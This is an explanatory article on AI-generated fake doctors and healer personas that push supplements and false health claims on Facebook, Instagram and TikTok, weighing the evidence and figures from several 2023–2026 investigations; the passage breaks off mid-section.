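# Fake AI-generated doctors and health misinformation on Facebook and TikTok

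## What is a fake AI doctor?

A fake AI doctor is an AI-generated figure in an online video or profile who looks like a medical professional. The figure may be invented, or it may imitate a real doctor saying things that doctor never said. These figures appear on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, usually in scrubs or a white coat, and the health advice they give is often false. Many of the accounts sell something, most often pills, powders or e-books, while others only attract viewers. Journalists and fact-checkers have reported on them since 2023.

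"Dr. John Valentine" is one of the more popular fake AI doctors. It is an avatar, a computer-generated figure that moves and speaks, and it appears in surgical scrubs on an account with more than 1.3 million followers. In a one-minute Instagram video, the avatar recommends soaking the feet in hydrogen peroxide, a household disinfectant, for ten minutes before bed. It promises that the immune system "resets" by morning and that chronic infections disappear within a week. The video drew more than 275,000 likes.

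Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported the case in January 2026. It had come across Taylor Coffman, an actor with a rare disease who writes about health. A relative had sent Coffman the video. She texted back a duck emoji, meaning "quack", and the relative replied, "this is a doctor and you're not". Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, called the peroxide claims "misleading and disturbing".

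One family's argument doesn't establish how many of the 1.3 million followers believe what they hear. It does show how the scrubs lend medical authority, because when Coffman argued about hydrogen peroxide, the relative responded by citing a credential.

### Three kinds of fake

Valentine is a synthetic doctor: someone invented the whole man, and he copies nobody.

A deepfake of a real doctor uses AI to copy the doctor's face or voice, so that they appear to say things they never said. The standard examples are the British television doctors Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee. BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos claiming to be UK's popular media medics* (2024) described fake videos of them promoting supposed fixes for high blood pressure and diabetes, and selling hemp gummies.

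Another type is the AI healer persona, an invented monk, grandmother or herbalist who gives health advice without claiming a medical degree. "Melanskia", who has more than 300,000 Instagram followers, appears as an Amish woman in a white head covering and wire-rim spectacles who milks cows and bakes bread on camera. She recommends a drink mix that supposedly clears "industrial waste" from the liver. *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, explained that she isn't real. "Yang Mun", an elderly monk in an orange robe, has 2.5 million followers on one Instagram profile alone. His messages are vaguer, for example that suffering comes from resisting the moment, and his website sells e-books for $10 to $50. For EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun*, journalists checked his videos with a detector and found SynthID, the invisible watermark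 that Google's AI tools leave in what they produce.

Whether a fake doctor is copied from a real person or invented determines who can object and what a suspicious viewer can check. When somebody copies Hilary Jones, he can complain, and a platform can compare the video with him. Valentine is invented, so there is no real person to complain or to compare with the video. Viewers can still check a public register of doctors, where an invented doctor won't appear. But that check can make a deepfake seem genuine, because the name on the register belongs to a real doctor. Melanskia is presented as an Amish woman with opinions about the liver, not as a doctor, so there is no medical licence to look up.

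Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls the copying of real clinicians "embodied authority transfer", meaning that a deepfake carries over trust that a particular person has earned. Malkoç separates this from fluent medical language, which any script can contain. The distinction is sensible, but Malkoç presents the framework as an untested proposal.

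These kinds overlap in practice. "Emilio Vega", an avatar whose profile claims only to specialise in natural medicine, gets comments that say "thank you, doctor". He appears in *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (July 2026), a report by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, which sorted 250 AI-generated profiles by persona and found that 25 of them also posed as health professionals. Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* traced a "Dr. kim Bado" to an actual physician, the head of obstetrics and gynaecology at a German hospital. The term "fake doctor" doesn't fit that account, although the physician's medical degree doesn't make the videos reliable.

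### What the videos sell, and how they find viewers

A great many of the products are dietary supplements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, defines the term in FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*. A supplement is something people swallow, such as a pill, gummy, powder or liquid, that contains a vitamin, mineral, herb or similar ingredient and carries the word "supplement" on its label. (Creams don't count, and neither does a foot bath.)

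US law treats supplements as a kind of food. A drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A supplement company generally doesn't have to send the FDA any evidence of safety, before or after the product goes on sale, and the FDA can't approve the product in advance. The company must have grounds for the claims on its label, and it may not offer the supplement as a treatment or cure for a disease, because a product sold that way is legally a drug. A seller may be tempted to have an avatar make the claims that the label can't, but this doesn't avoid the rule, because the FDA also considers advertising when it judges what a product is for.

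The person who posts the video can earn money from someone else's product without holding stock or having any medical knowledge. They can do this through affiliate marketing, in which a seller pays a commission to whoever's link or video led to a sale. TikTok has built this into its app through TikTok Shop, which launched fully in the United States on September 12, 2023. Sellers can set any commission above zero, and creators choose products to promote from a catalogue. A video can carry a product tag that lets viewers buy without leaving the app.

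Making a fake AI doctor doesn't require a camera. Daily Dot's *AI creators on TikTok* looked at identical-looking young women in scrubs, each claiming more than a decade of experience in some medical specialty. Many came from an app called Captions. The user picks a ready-made avatar and gives it a script, and the app makes the video, so the user can change the doctor's specialty by editing a line of text.

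Production this cheap leads to AI slop, which is low-quality, repetitive AI content made in bulk to attract views or sales. Some of it sells nothing and makes money from advertising instead. *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes dozens of such YouTube channels for older viewers. One of them, Senior Power Daily, had released 304 videos within months of its first. AI apparently writes the scripts and invents the supporting research. The article checked all 65 scientific references in the most popular videos of four such channels and found only five.

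This matters more because people no longer see only what they asked to see. Social media feeds used to consist mostly of posts from friends and accounts the user had chosen to follow. TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, selects videos based on the user's behaviour instead. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, points out that the feed draws on signals such as how long a new user watches a video, which gives people less explicit control over what they see next. TikTok says its system predicts how likely a user is to interact with each candidate video and shows the ones that score highest. As TikTok describes it, the score doesn't measure whether a video is true. Lingering on a clip about joint pain can therefore affect what a person is shown next, whether they watched out of interest or disbelief.

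Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, have also shifted toward recommended videos. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* reports evidence from the US government's monopoly case against Meta that friends' posts took up 17 percent of users' time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes the judge's description of feeds full of "short unconnected videos recommended by AI", where "unconnected" means that the videos come from the recommendation system and not from a friend. A follower count is therefore a poor measure of a fake doctor's audience, because many people will see Valentine without following him and some followers may never see him again.

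### From nodding heads to invented physicians

Sellers on TikTok were borrowing doctors' authority before AI-generated doctors appeared. In 2021, sellers of weight-loss supplements used stock photos of doctors, or reused one clip of a real doctor nodding and smiling as if reacting to somebody's results.

AI-generated fake doctors appeared in 2023. That August, Little (2023), in *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok*, reported for the watchdog group Media Matters that TikTok Shop merchants seemed to be taking videos of real doctors and laying new digital faces over them. The split-screen clips showed a product such as a fat-burning cream or tooth whitener in one half and a doctor silently approving in the other. The editing was careless, and some of the figures still wore scrubs embroidered with the names of real physicians who have large TikTok followings. One of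 these physicians, Dana Brems, appeared to have the face of the singer Selena Gomez. The videos had more than 10 million views, and all the products linked to the same store. Little identified the fakes by eye, from flickering edges and wrong shadows, but the mismatched names and faces are hard to explain unless the videos were altered.

By October 2023, DW's *Fact check* (2023) had found wholly invented doctors on Facebook and Instagram, many of them speaking Hindi, so the dates don't support a progression in which scammers first copied famous people and only later invented new ones. One fake doctor claimed in a video with 2.1 million clicks that chia seeds could get diabetes under control. Another claimed that a recipe of almonds, fennel and sugar candy could cure any brain disease. These early synthetic doctors were stiff, more or less a still picture with a moving mouth, and an expert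 DW consulted thought them easy to spot.

Copies of known people got most of the attention in 2024, perhaps because a stiff stranger was less persuasive than a familiar face. Bitdefender's *Deep Dive on Supplement Scams* (2024) reports more than 1,000 deepfake videos, in languages from Latvian to Portuguese, among the health scams the security company collected on Meta's platforms from March to May of that year. The videos impersonate celebrities such as Brad Pitt and Cristiano Ronaldo as well as physicians such as Heinz Lüscher and Mihail Pautov. Bitdefender doesn't say how many videos showed each person, so the figure is not a count of deepfaked doctors, though it is often cited as one. The report also puts the number of supplement ads at "over 40" in one place and at tens of thousands in another, presumably counting products the first time and individual ads the second. Bitdefender also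 has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells protection against scams. Its figures are good enough to show that the scams were an international business, but they don't establish much else.

The BMJ's report on Jones, Mosley and Chatterjee followed in July. It was journalism that had not been peer reviewed, and it relied partly on searches by John Cormack, a retired doctor who was trying to gauge the scale of the problem. Mosley had died earlier in 2024, but fakes of him kept circulating. In an AFP story carried by Guardian Nigeria, the deepfake specialist Henry Ajder said that doctor deepfakes "really took off this year".

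By March 2025, the invented people were more fluent and played a wider range of roles, of which doctor was only one. *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025) describes one account's series of videos for a hair oil. The saleswoman was presented at different times as a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of the best-paid plastic surgeon in Korea. Other creators and brands used the same image under other identities.

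AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of the Australian news agency AAP, found a cruder local version in October 2025. Jackson (2025), in *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook*, examined several pages that claimed to belong to doctors in Australian cities:

- "Dr Garcia" of Melbourne had two left arms and six digits on one hand. Her cover photo showed a group of doctors in Philadelphia, and somebody in Hong Kong ran the page.
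- "Dr Audrey Sinclair" of Bondi Junction had a portrait from a stock-photo site, which listed it as AI-generated.
- "Dr Selena Harvey", supposedly a sex therapist in Sydney, had several near-identical pages. Jackson traced the management of her page to users in Nigeria, Afghanistan and Mozambique.

None of the supposed doctors Jackson investigated was on the national register of health practitioners. Their audiences could be small (Garcia had about 1,300 followers). Some pages reposted sound advice from legitimate sources, while others pushed medicines with false claims of regulatory approval. Even a page that gives sound advice under a false name can be sold once it has an audience.

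In Indicator's investigation of January 26, 2026, the reporter Craig Silverman identified more than two dozen accounts, including Valentine's, that featured synthetic doctors or other medical professionals on Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Together they had more than 8.5 million followers or subscribers, counting people more than once if they followed several of the accounts. Valentine's account had roughly 15 percent of that total. Drawing on Indicator's findings, Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) noted that the operators copy one another's scripts and whole videos. This makes it hard to tell how many businesses are involved.

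People still copy real doctors, even though inventing them has become easy. In February 2026 Science Feedback, a fact-checking non-profit, searched TikTok for "doctor advice" and within a few hours found 18 accounts that posted AI-generated doctors. Some were imitations of real physicians, including the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis, and Full Fact's *Revealed* documents similar imitations of academics. Fake doctors had become cheaper to make and more polished since 2023. The deepfakes of that year could only nod, and each had to be built on a clip of a real doctor. Valentine talks for a minute at a time, needs no such clip, and is easy to replace. After Indicator's report, Meta, TikTok and YouTube removed 19 of the accounts it described. Six months later, the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers.

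## What did the reports of July 2026 find, and how good are their numbers?

The New York Times published its investigation on July 21, 2026, as a video titled "The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed". On July 27, the Guardian covered a study of TikTok searches, and Maldita.es released its analysis of Instagram. Maldita.es released its analysis of Facebook in September. A fifth set of figures, on health ads in the European Union, dates from April. These numbers aren't comparable because the Times and the EU study counted ads, the TikTok study counted search results, and Maldita.es counted accounts.

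### The Times and its hundreds of ads

The Times examined hundreds of social media ads for supplements, according to *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026). The speakers were AI avatars that resembled physicians or practitioners of traditional Eastern medicine and displayed fake credentials in fake offices. The ads repeatedly used the same props, including American flags and suburban settings. One ad claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication does.

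Ayala (2026) reports in *Spot the Difference* that the investigation found hundreds of AI-generated influencers, but the other accounts of it describe hundreds of ads. The two counts can differ because one avatar can appear in dozens of ads, and hundreds of ads is the safer reading because the other accounts agree on it. None of the accounts gives an exact total or explains how the reporters found the ads, which months the investigation covered or how many ads ran on each platform, so the figure can't be used to work out how common such ads are.

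The investigation does show that ads got past Meta's and TikTok's checks. Meta told the Times that it labels AI-generated content, and TikTok said that it removes misleading health claims, but Ayala reports that many examples stayed live until the Times alerted the companies. A handful of live ads is enough to show this, however the reporters chose them. The supply is probably far larger than the sample, since one Chinese agency told the Times that it makes about 1,200 AI video ads a day, though not only for supplements.

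The claim about the audience is less well supported. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* describes the targets as older women. 星島日報's *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (2026), a same-day article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, describes them as middle-aged and older American women. Neither explains how the Times knew this. A reporter can learn an ad's audience from the advertiser's targeting settings or guess it from the scenery and ailments in the ad, which is much weaker evidence. Pamela Wundrow, the buyer the Times profiled, is 71 and fits the description, but she is one person and the reporters chose her.

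### Hallam's TikTok searches

The Guardian's article was based on a study by Hallam, a British digital marketing agency. Hallam opened a new TikTok account to reduce the influence of viewing history and searched for 25 terms, ranging from "health tips" and "doctor advice" to "investing", "career hack" and "parliament". The researchers collected the top videos for each term with a scraping tool called Zeeschuimer and reviewed every video by hand for signs of AI. They found such signs in 235 of 1,198 videos, or 19.6 percent.

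Health had the highest share of any category, at 40 percent. That figure is the average of five searches: 84 percent for "health tips", 44 for "fitness", 28 for "doctor advice", 24 for "nutrition tips" and 18 for "mental health tips". The exact average is 39.6 percent, so Hallam's figure is correctly rounded. At 50 videos per search, that is 99 of 250 videos.

But 42 of the 99 came from the search for "health tips". Without that search, the share falls to 28.5 percent. The average also gives "mental health tips" and "health tips" equal weight, regardless of how many people type each phrase. A different agency that searched five other health phrases could have found 25 percent or 60 percent without making a mistake.

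The comparison with other subjects is more reliable. If each health search returned 50 videos, reviewers flagged 136 of the 948 videos from the other 20 searches, about 14 percent. Hallam used the same method for every search, so AI does seem to be more common in health results than in results about money or careers. The reviewers could only have created a gap that wide by being much more suspicious of health videos.

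The bigger problem is what Hallam counted as a sign of AI. The list includes synthetic voices, AI-style footage and visual glitches, but also repetitive script structures, caption styles and AI-generated music. The 84 percent could therefore include a real nurse who gives sound advice over an AI backing track, or a person who films himself reading a popular script. It would also miss any synthetic doctor good enough to fool the reviewers. Hallam didn't publish a count of videos of people posing as doctors, or of videos with false advice. The search closest to the subject is "doctor advice", where the reviewers flagged 28 percent, or 14 videos, so they caught at most 14 fake doctors in that search.

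Some of the coverage went beyond what Hallam measured. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reported AI content in 40 percent of the "most-viewed health videos on the platform". Hallam looked at the highest-ranked videos in five searches. Those aren't necessarily the most viewed, and five searches don't cover the whole platform. A summary of the Guardian's article by pslhub (2026), a patient safety site, attributes most of the AI videos to "a growing number" of deepfake accounts that resemble real doctors. Hallam's published results don't include the share of AI videos that came from such accounts, and they can't show growth because Hallam measured only once.

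The Next Web also reports that the top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views. Hallam's write-up gives likes, comments and shares but no views, so it's unclear how many videos went into that average. Because the average covers only the most successful videos, the typical AI health video may have a small fraction of that audience.

Then there is the matter of mistakes. The reviewers relied on their own eyes and ears, and Hallam reports no error rate. Some invented error rates show how much this could matter. Suppose that the reviewers caught 90 percent of the AI videos and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the ordinary ones. If *p* is the true share of AI videos, the share they flag is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.196 gives *p* = 0.12, so Hallam's "one in five" would really be about one in eight. The same error rates would move "health tips" in the other direction, from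 84 percent to about 92. Misjudgements of this size could badly distort the overall figure, then, while leaving the result for "health tips" more or less intact. (They would shift the health average only from 40 percent to 37.)

Hallam presented sharing as the clearest warning sign in its engagement data. AI videos averaged 7,856 shares and other videos 7,221, a difference of about 9 percent. But AI videos got 36 percent fewer likes and 37 percent fewer comments. People may pass these videos on without liking them, perhaps to a relative with a health problem or to a friend as a joke. The gap in shares could also be chance, since a single viral video could account for the extra 635 shares per video, or about 149,000 across all 235 videos. Hallam published averages without medians, so readers can't check this. The engagement figures also cover all 25 searches, including the ones about banking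 and voting, so they don't describe health videos in particular.

TikTok rejected the study in a statement quoted by The Next Web, saying that Hallam is a marketing agency with a commercial stake and that the findings are "not an accurate reflection of our platform". Hallam does have a commercial stake, since it sells search and social media services, its write-up includes advice for brands that use TikTok, and a figure like 84 percent is good publicity. That is a reason to check the work, and Hallam made checking fairly easy by publishing its method and its results for individual searches, without which most of the weaknesses above would not be visible.

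The other half of TikTok's objection is correct, because the top results for 25 phrases, shown to one new account, aren't a cross-section of TikTok. But TikTok is better placed than anyone to give an accurate figure, since it knows which videos carry AI labels and how often people watch them. Its fuller reply, in IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese report on the Guardian's article, lists its work against misinformation but gives no alternative figure. TikTok also took down the videos that the Guardian had flagged, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. This suggests that it had no defence of those examples, though Hallam's percentages could still be too high.

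### Maldita.es on Instagram

Maldita.es searched for AI accounts and described the ones it found, whereas Hallam counted how many videos in a set were AI. The Maldita.es team found some of its 250 profiles in Instagram's feed and others by searching the followers of the first ones. It collected the data on July 20 and 21, 2026. Together, the profiles had more than 45,600 posts and 53.7 million followers. They published in at least seven languages, and 61.2 percent used English.

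The team had better grounds than Hallam for calling the content AI-generated. It used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for the SynthID watermark, and recorded visible watermarks from video tools, Meta's own AI labels, and profiles whose owners described themselves as AI creators. False positives are therefore less likely, but the sample leans toward accounts that are easy to confirm, such as those that use Google's tools or admit to using AI. Operators who remove watermarks and ignore the labelling rules are more likely to be missed.

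Most of the 250 Instagram accounts feature AI-generated healers rather than doctors. Maldita.es put 94 in a "holistic" group, whose members call themselves holistic experts or appear in what look like consulting rooms. Another 82 claim ancestral wisdom, often as monks or traditional healers. Wise elders, mostly in rural settings, account for 61, and religious figures such as nuns and Amish women for 13. Across these groups, 25 accounts, a tenth of the sample, also pose as health professionals.

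The profiles have about 215,000 followers on average, but the counts vary widely. Ernesto Salute, an Italian mountain dweller, has 271, while Ming San, who looks like a Tibetan monk, has 1.2 million. A separate article by Maldita.es (2026) describes at least 50 accounts that spread health disinformation in Spanish, led by "Yan Chen" with more than 1.3 million followers. These are almost certainly the same 50 Spanish-language profiles included in the larger analysis, so adding them to the 250 would count them twice.

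According to Maldita.es, 192 of the 250 profiles (76.8 percent) were created in the first half of 2026. This may reflect rapid growth, but the sample only includes profiles that still existed in July, and some of those had disappeared by July 27. If the platform keeps deleting old profiles and new ones replace them, most would be recent even if the total number stayed steady. On the other hand, some profiles took on their current role long after they were created. "Jae Kim Skin", created in 2022, was posting about parents and newborns in February 2025 and now gives advice on facial care. Of the 250 profiles, 131 have changed their names at least once, and "Herbalance Lab" has done so 11 times.

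### Do the 250 accounts have a common owner?

Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* argues that the many similarities between the profiles are evidence of coordination. The profile descriptions follow one formula: who the character is, why you should trust them, what you will gain, and where to click. More than 95 percent contain emojis, often the same few. Six accounts use the name Chen and three use Shen. Two monks, one with a Spanish name and the other with a garbled English one, have the same profile picture.

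The article contains a good alternative explanation. Daniel Fernández-Viagas, a cybersecurity expert who helped with the analysis, points to public and commercial collections of prompts and templates for writing such scripts and creating credible avatars. Hundreds of strangers who buy the same template will produce profiles that look like one company's work. They will also copy whatever is already popular, such as a monk called Chen with a million followers.

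Maldita.es also found that 57.4 percent of the accounts follow others in the group, but its method probably inflates this figure. The team found some of the profiles by looking through the followers of those it already had, so an account that follows its competitors was more likely to enter the sample than one that follows nobody. It then checked whom each profile followed to find more of the same kind. A sample collected this way would include some accounts that follow each other even if no owner connected them.

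Shared websites and contact details are stronger evidence that the accounts are connected. The websites selling e-books for Monk Chen and for the friar Fray Lorenzo are identical. Both charge €9.99, reduced from a supposed €19.99, and both carry the same review by a "María R." Díaz-Merry (2026) examined similar accounts for VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking service of Spain's public broadcaster. 澎湃新闻's *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026) recounts that two websites linked to the fake healers Sofía and Eduardo sold the same e-book at €12.99 and used the same email address. A website template could explain a matching layout and even a placeholder review, but two sites are less likely to share an email address by accident.

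A person behind one of the accounts also told Maldita.es that they ran campaigns for different products across various profiles (*Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”*, 2026). Some operators therefore have several accounts each, but this doesn't show that one owner is behind all 250, and the published evidence doesn't allow even a rough estimate of the number of operators. "Network" is a reasonable word for accounts that share methods, products and sometimes websites, as long as it isn't taken to mean a single organisation.

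Maldita.es's counts also contain small inconsistencies. It reports 23 accounts selling a book of 200 home remedies in one article and 11 in the other, and it names the book's supposed author as Marina López in one passage and Marina Martín in another. These inconsistencies don't change the overall findings much, but they suggest some caution with figures as precise as 57.4 percent, because people compiled the categories by hand.

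### Two different groups of 25

Maldita.es published two more Instagram articles that are easy to confuse, each covering 25 accounts with nearly 400 million views. *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* covers profiles that pose as health professionals. The other article covers profiles with Meta's verified badge, the blue check, which is supposed to show that Meta has confirmed who is behind an account.

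| | Posing as health professionals | Carrying the verified badge |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | Calls itself "doctor" or "dr", or uses medical credentials or props | AI persona that gives health advice and has the badge |
| Followers | More than 3.6 million | More than 5 million |
| Video views | More than 397 million | More than 389 million |
| Example | "Doctor" Huang, who claims to dissolve kidney stones | "Baba Matryona", a Siberian village healer |

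Three of the supposed health professionals also have the badge, so adding the two view counts could count some videos twice. Maldita.es's main article credits those three with more than 800,000 followers *each*, which doesn't fit its other figures. Together they would have more than 2.4 million followers, and two more accounts in the group, Felipe Nutrition and Doctor Salori, have about 1.4 million between them. Those five accounts alone would exceed the total reported for all 25. The 800,000 figure is most likely the combined total for the three.

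Views are also very unevenly distributed. One video by "Doctor" Huang has more than 49 million, about an eighth of the total for the 25 supposed professionals. Several accounts in that group have over 200 times as many views as followers, so Instagram must be showing the videos to many people who never chose to follow a fake doctor. This is some of the best evidence in any of the investigations that recommendation matters more than following. However, Maldita.es noticed these accounts partly because Instagram's feed had shown them, and less successful fakes would have been harder to notice.

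### Facebook: more grandmothers than doctors

Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* used the same approach on Facebook between August 24 and 28, 2026. It collected 232 profiles and pages in English and Spanish, with 81.5 million followers. It reported that 36.2 percent of these accounts publish videos featuring AI-generated characters who pose as doctors.

That percentage combines two groups. Maldita.es identified 37 accounts whose avatars pose as doctors, with white coats, stethoscopes and names like "Dr Rafael Vega", and examined 47 Spanish-language pages with words such as "remedies" or "natural" in their names. Together they make 84 out of 232, or 36.2 percent. But the pages are less clearly fake doctors, because they post recipes, infographics and pictures, some of which include an AI-generated doctor for credibility. A page called "Salud Verde" ("Green Health") that adds a doctor to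 a recipe isn't claiming to be one. Counting only accounts that present themselves as doctors, the share is 16 percent.

Followers are distributed even more unevenly. The other 148 accounts, which feature grandmothers, healers, Amish characters and coaches, have 70.7 million of the 81.5 million followers, or about 480,000 per account on average. The doctors and the remedy pages together have the remaining 10.8 million (13 percent), or roughly 130,000 per account.

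The healers may be more appealing. Natalia Martín, a psychologist whom Maldita.es consulted, thinks that people who distrust conventional medicine may be more likely to believe somebody who seems relatable. It's also possible that Facebook removes fake doctors faster or that the healer accounts are older. When a report about fake doctors quotes the figure of 81 million followers, most of those followers are following characters who don't claim to be doctors.

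The findings on cancer come from an even smaller group, the 29 of the 37 doctor accounts that publish in Spanish. Twelve of them (41 percent) made unsupported claims about cancer, and some of those 12 told viewers that certain fruits starve cancer cells. This is a serious finding, but it is limited evidence about doctor avatars in English, because the team had only eight of them.

There was also more evidence of shared operators on Facebook. Eleven of the profiles give the same contact email address or telephone number, and ten of these link to supposed job offers unrelated to health. As on Instagram, this evidence connects only a cluster of the accounts in the sample.

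### The 350,549 ads in the European Union

The largest number of ads reported comes from Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2026), by Aleksandra Atanasova and four colleagues. Reset Tech is a non-profit headquartered in Germany. Its report of April 15, 2026 covers paid ads for "nutra", the trade's term for a loose category of supplements, herbal extracts and similar products. The team collected 350,549 ads from 22,320 Facebook pages. Another 2,073 ads on Google bring the total to the more than 352,000 cited in The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026).

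The researchers began in 2024 with about 20 products and expanded the list to 390. To decide whether to add a product, they checked whether it was advertised on social media, whether its advertiser also promoted products already on the list, and whether it appeared on certain linked sales websites. They then searched Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads on its platforms, for product names, advertisers and stock phrases such as "Why are the pharmacies silent?", which turned up in every official language of the EU. Health authorities or consumer organisations had flagged 76 of the 390 products as illegal, unsafe or harmful.

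This is a much more systematic collection than any of the July investigations, and the team is open about its gaps. Old ads disappear from the archive, so nearly all the ads collected are from 2023 or later, though the earliest date from 2020. Some of the sales websites listed 600 to 800 products, most of which the team couldn't verify and left out. The most important gap for fake doctors is in video ads, which include any that show a talking AI doctor. Keyword searches couldn't reliably find these ads, because the archive can match a product name only if it appears in the text or a still image.

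Many of the 350,549 ads used ordinary photographs, edited pictures or only text, so the total is not a count of AI doctors. Reset Tech describes a shift since 2025 toward AI-generated content, including deepfakes of real doctors and wholly synthetic ones, but doesn't say how many ads contained it. It did find at least 230 real medical professionals named in the text of the ads, and 1,480 advertising pages with medical titles or specialties in their usernames. The names alone can't be used to tell which advertisers used AI to borrow a doctor's authority and which used a stolen photo.

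The ads had a total "reach" of 878 million in the EU, which has about 450 million inhabitants. Facebook defines reach as the number of different people who saw an ad. Reset Tech added up the reach of every ad, so a person who saw 30 of them counts 30 times, as the report explains. In Hungary, which has fewer than 10 million people, the total was 110 million. The average reach across the EU was about 2,500 people per ad. The advertisers evidently rely on huge numbers of small, disposable ads rather than a few synthetic doctors with millions of followers each.

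Reset Tech had data on the age brackets that advertisers chose, which screenshots can't provide. It concludes that the campaign targets older people, with "the majority" of ads in brackets starting at 35 or above. But it counts 154,000 such ads, which is 44 percent and not a majority. It reaches roughly 300,000 by including ads for people aged 18 to 65 or 25 to 65, which are weak evidence of targeting older people. The audience also skewed male, probably because many of the products were for prostate trouble and sexual health. If the Times is right that its American ads targeted older women, either the two investigations caught different parts of the business or different products attract different audiences. In both cases, it would be wrong to describe fake health advertising in general as aimed at older women.

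The number of ads a study finds depends partly on how it searches. AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) also used Meta's Ad Library and found more than 46,000 ads with unapproved drugs or deceptive health claims, which had appeared on European screens over 292 million times since 2023. A year later, Reset Tech had found more than seven times as many ads. Some of the difference may be growth, but Reset Tech also searched for more products and had been collecting ads since 2024. Both totals are minimums, since researchers who know more product names will find more ads.

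### What a percentage would require

Maldita.es says that its Instagram sample doesn't cover every such profile but "does represent the phenomenon". The 250 accounts are real examples and show how such accounts work, but they aren't statistically representative. The team included only AI-generated accounts, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of Instagram's health accounts, or of the health videos people watch there, is fake. The Times and Reset Tech reports have the same limitation. Of the four reports, only Hallam's gives a share, and it is a share of the top results on a search page.

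Measuring how common these videos are would require a random sample of health videos, ideally weighted by views so that the result reflects what people see rather than what they upload. At least two people would have to judge each video independently, answering separate questions about whether it uses AI, whether it shows a fake doctor, and whether it gives false advice. The platforms could easily draw such a sample, but outsiders would have to recruit volunteers who agree to share their feeds.

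Estimating the number of accounts is more feasible, because comparing two independent lists shows roughly how many accounts each has missed. Suppose one team lists 250 accounts, another lists 100, and 25 appear on both lists. The first team has then found a quarter of the second team's accounts. If it also found a quarter of all accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both start from Instagram's recommendations, they will be shown the same popular accounts, and the estimate will be too low. Even a low estimate would be better than a list whose completeness nobody can judge.

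Follower totals are nearly useless for estimating how many people follow these accounts. Like Indicator's total, they count a person once for every account followed, and 13.2 percent of the Facebook profiles are also on Instagram. Adding 53.7 million and 81.5 million would therefore not give a meaningful total. Only Meta can tell how many different people these figures represent, and how many of the followers are real people.

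Belief is even harder to measure, although comments can seem to show it. Maldita.es mentions three Instagram videos by invented healers, one of whom suggests dabbing cola on moles to remove them. Together the videos had more than 383,600 views and 1,445 comments, many apparently from users who took the healers for real people. There was only one comment for every 265 views, and the people who wrote nothing may have believed the advice, laughed at it or scrolled past. Some people also comment to get something in return. The comments under a Facebook video by "Dr Alejandro Gómez" consist largely of the word "NATURAL", because the post tells viewers to write it if they want an e-book.

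## Who makes the videos, and how do they earn money?

Most of the people reporters have found behind fake AI doctors are marketers. Some work alone, and others work for agencies or the companies that own the products they promote. They earn money when viewers buy something, when a platform pays for views, or when they sell the account.

### Making a liver video

In February 2026, Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, posted a YouTube video titled "This AI TikTok Shop Video Made Me $67,420 (Here's How)". In it, he and another YouTuber, Jimmy Farley, explain how he made an ad called "Nigerian SECRET to CLEAN LIVER!!" for the supplement brand Rosabella. 404 Media's July 2026 article *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes his method.

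Chang started with a script that another account, "liverboosthub11", had posted. He changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product while few Americans knew about it. He then generated pictures of two Black women. One wears a surgical mask and points up at the other, who stands on a stage. The woman in the mask asks why nobody is talking about what the speaker said, which Chang said "builds curiosity, builds intrigue". The speaker delivers the copied script in a synthetic voice called "Latisha 1". Chang picked it from a list of voices he had created, which also included "Sad Black Woman in Car". Finally, he used editing software to match the voice to the pictures.

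The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok. 404 Media doesn't describe either woman as a doctor, though the mask makes the scene look medical. A few more words of instruction would have added a white coat. None of the steps included checking whether the product helps the liver.

Chang usually makes his AI influencers look old. His favourite category is "elderly health". He says people see the old as wiser and trust someone close to their own age. His advice for selling to a 50-year-old is to "make your avatar 50 years old".

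The words in these videos often come from real people. Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, told 404 Media that the videos' makers take stories that have worked for human wellness influencers and feed them into AI tools to sell other products. A claim can therefore pass from one product to another without anyone checking it.

### Scripts that ask for invented studies

Makers who don't copy a script can have AI write one. For *This is Medical Advice* (August 2026), Sumter monitored 150 YouTube channels that give older people AI-generated medical advice. He also collected the prompts (written instructions for an AI model) that makers share in online groups.

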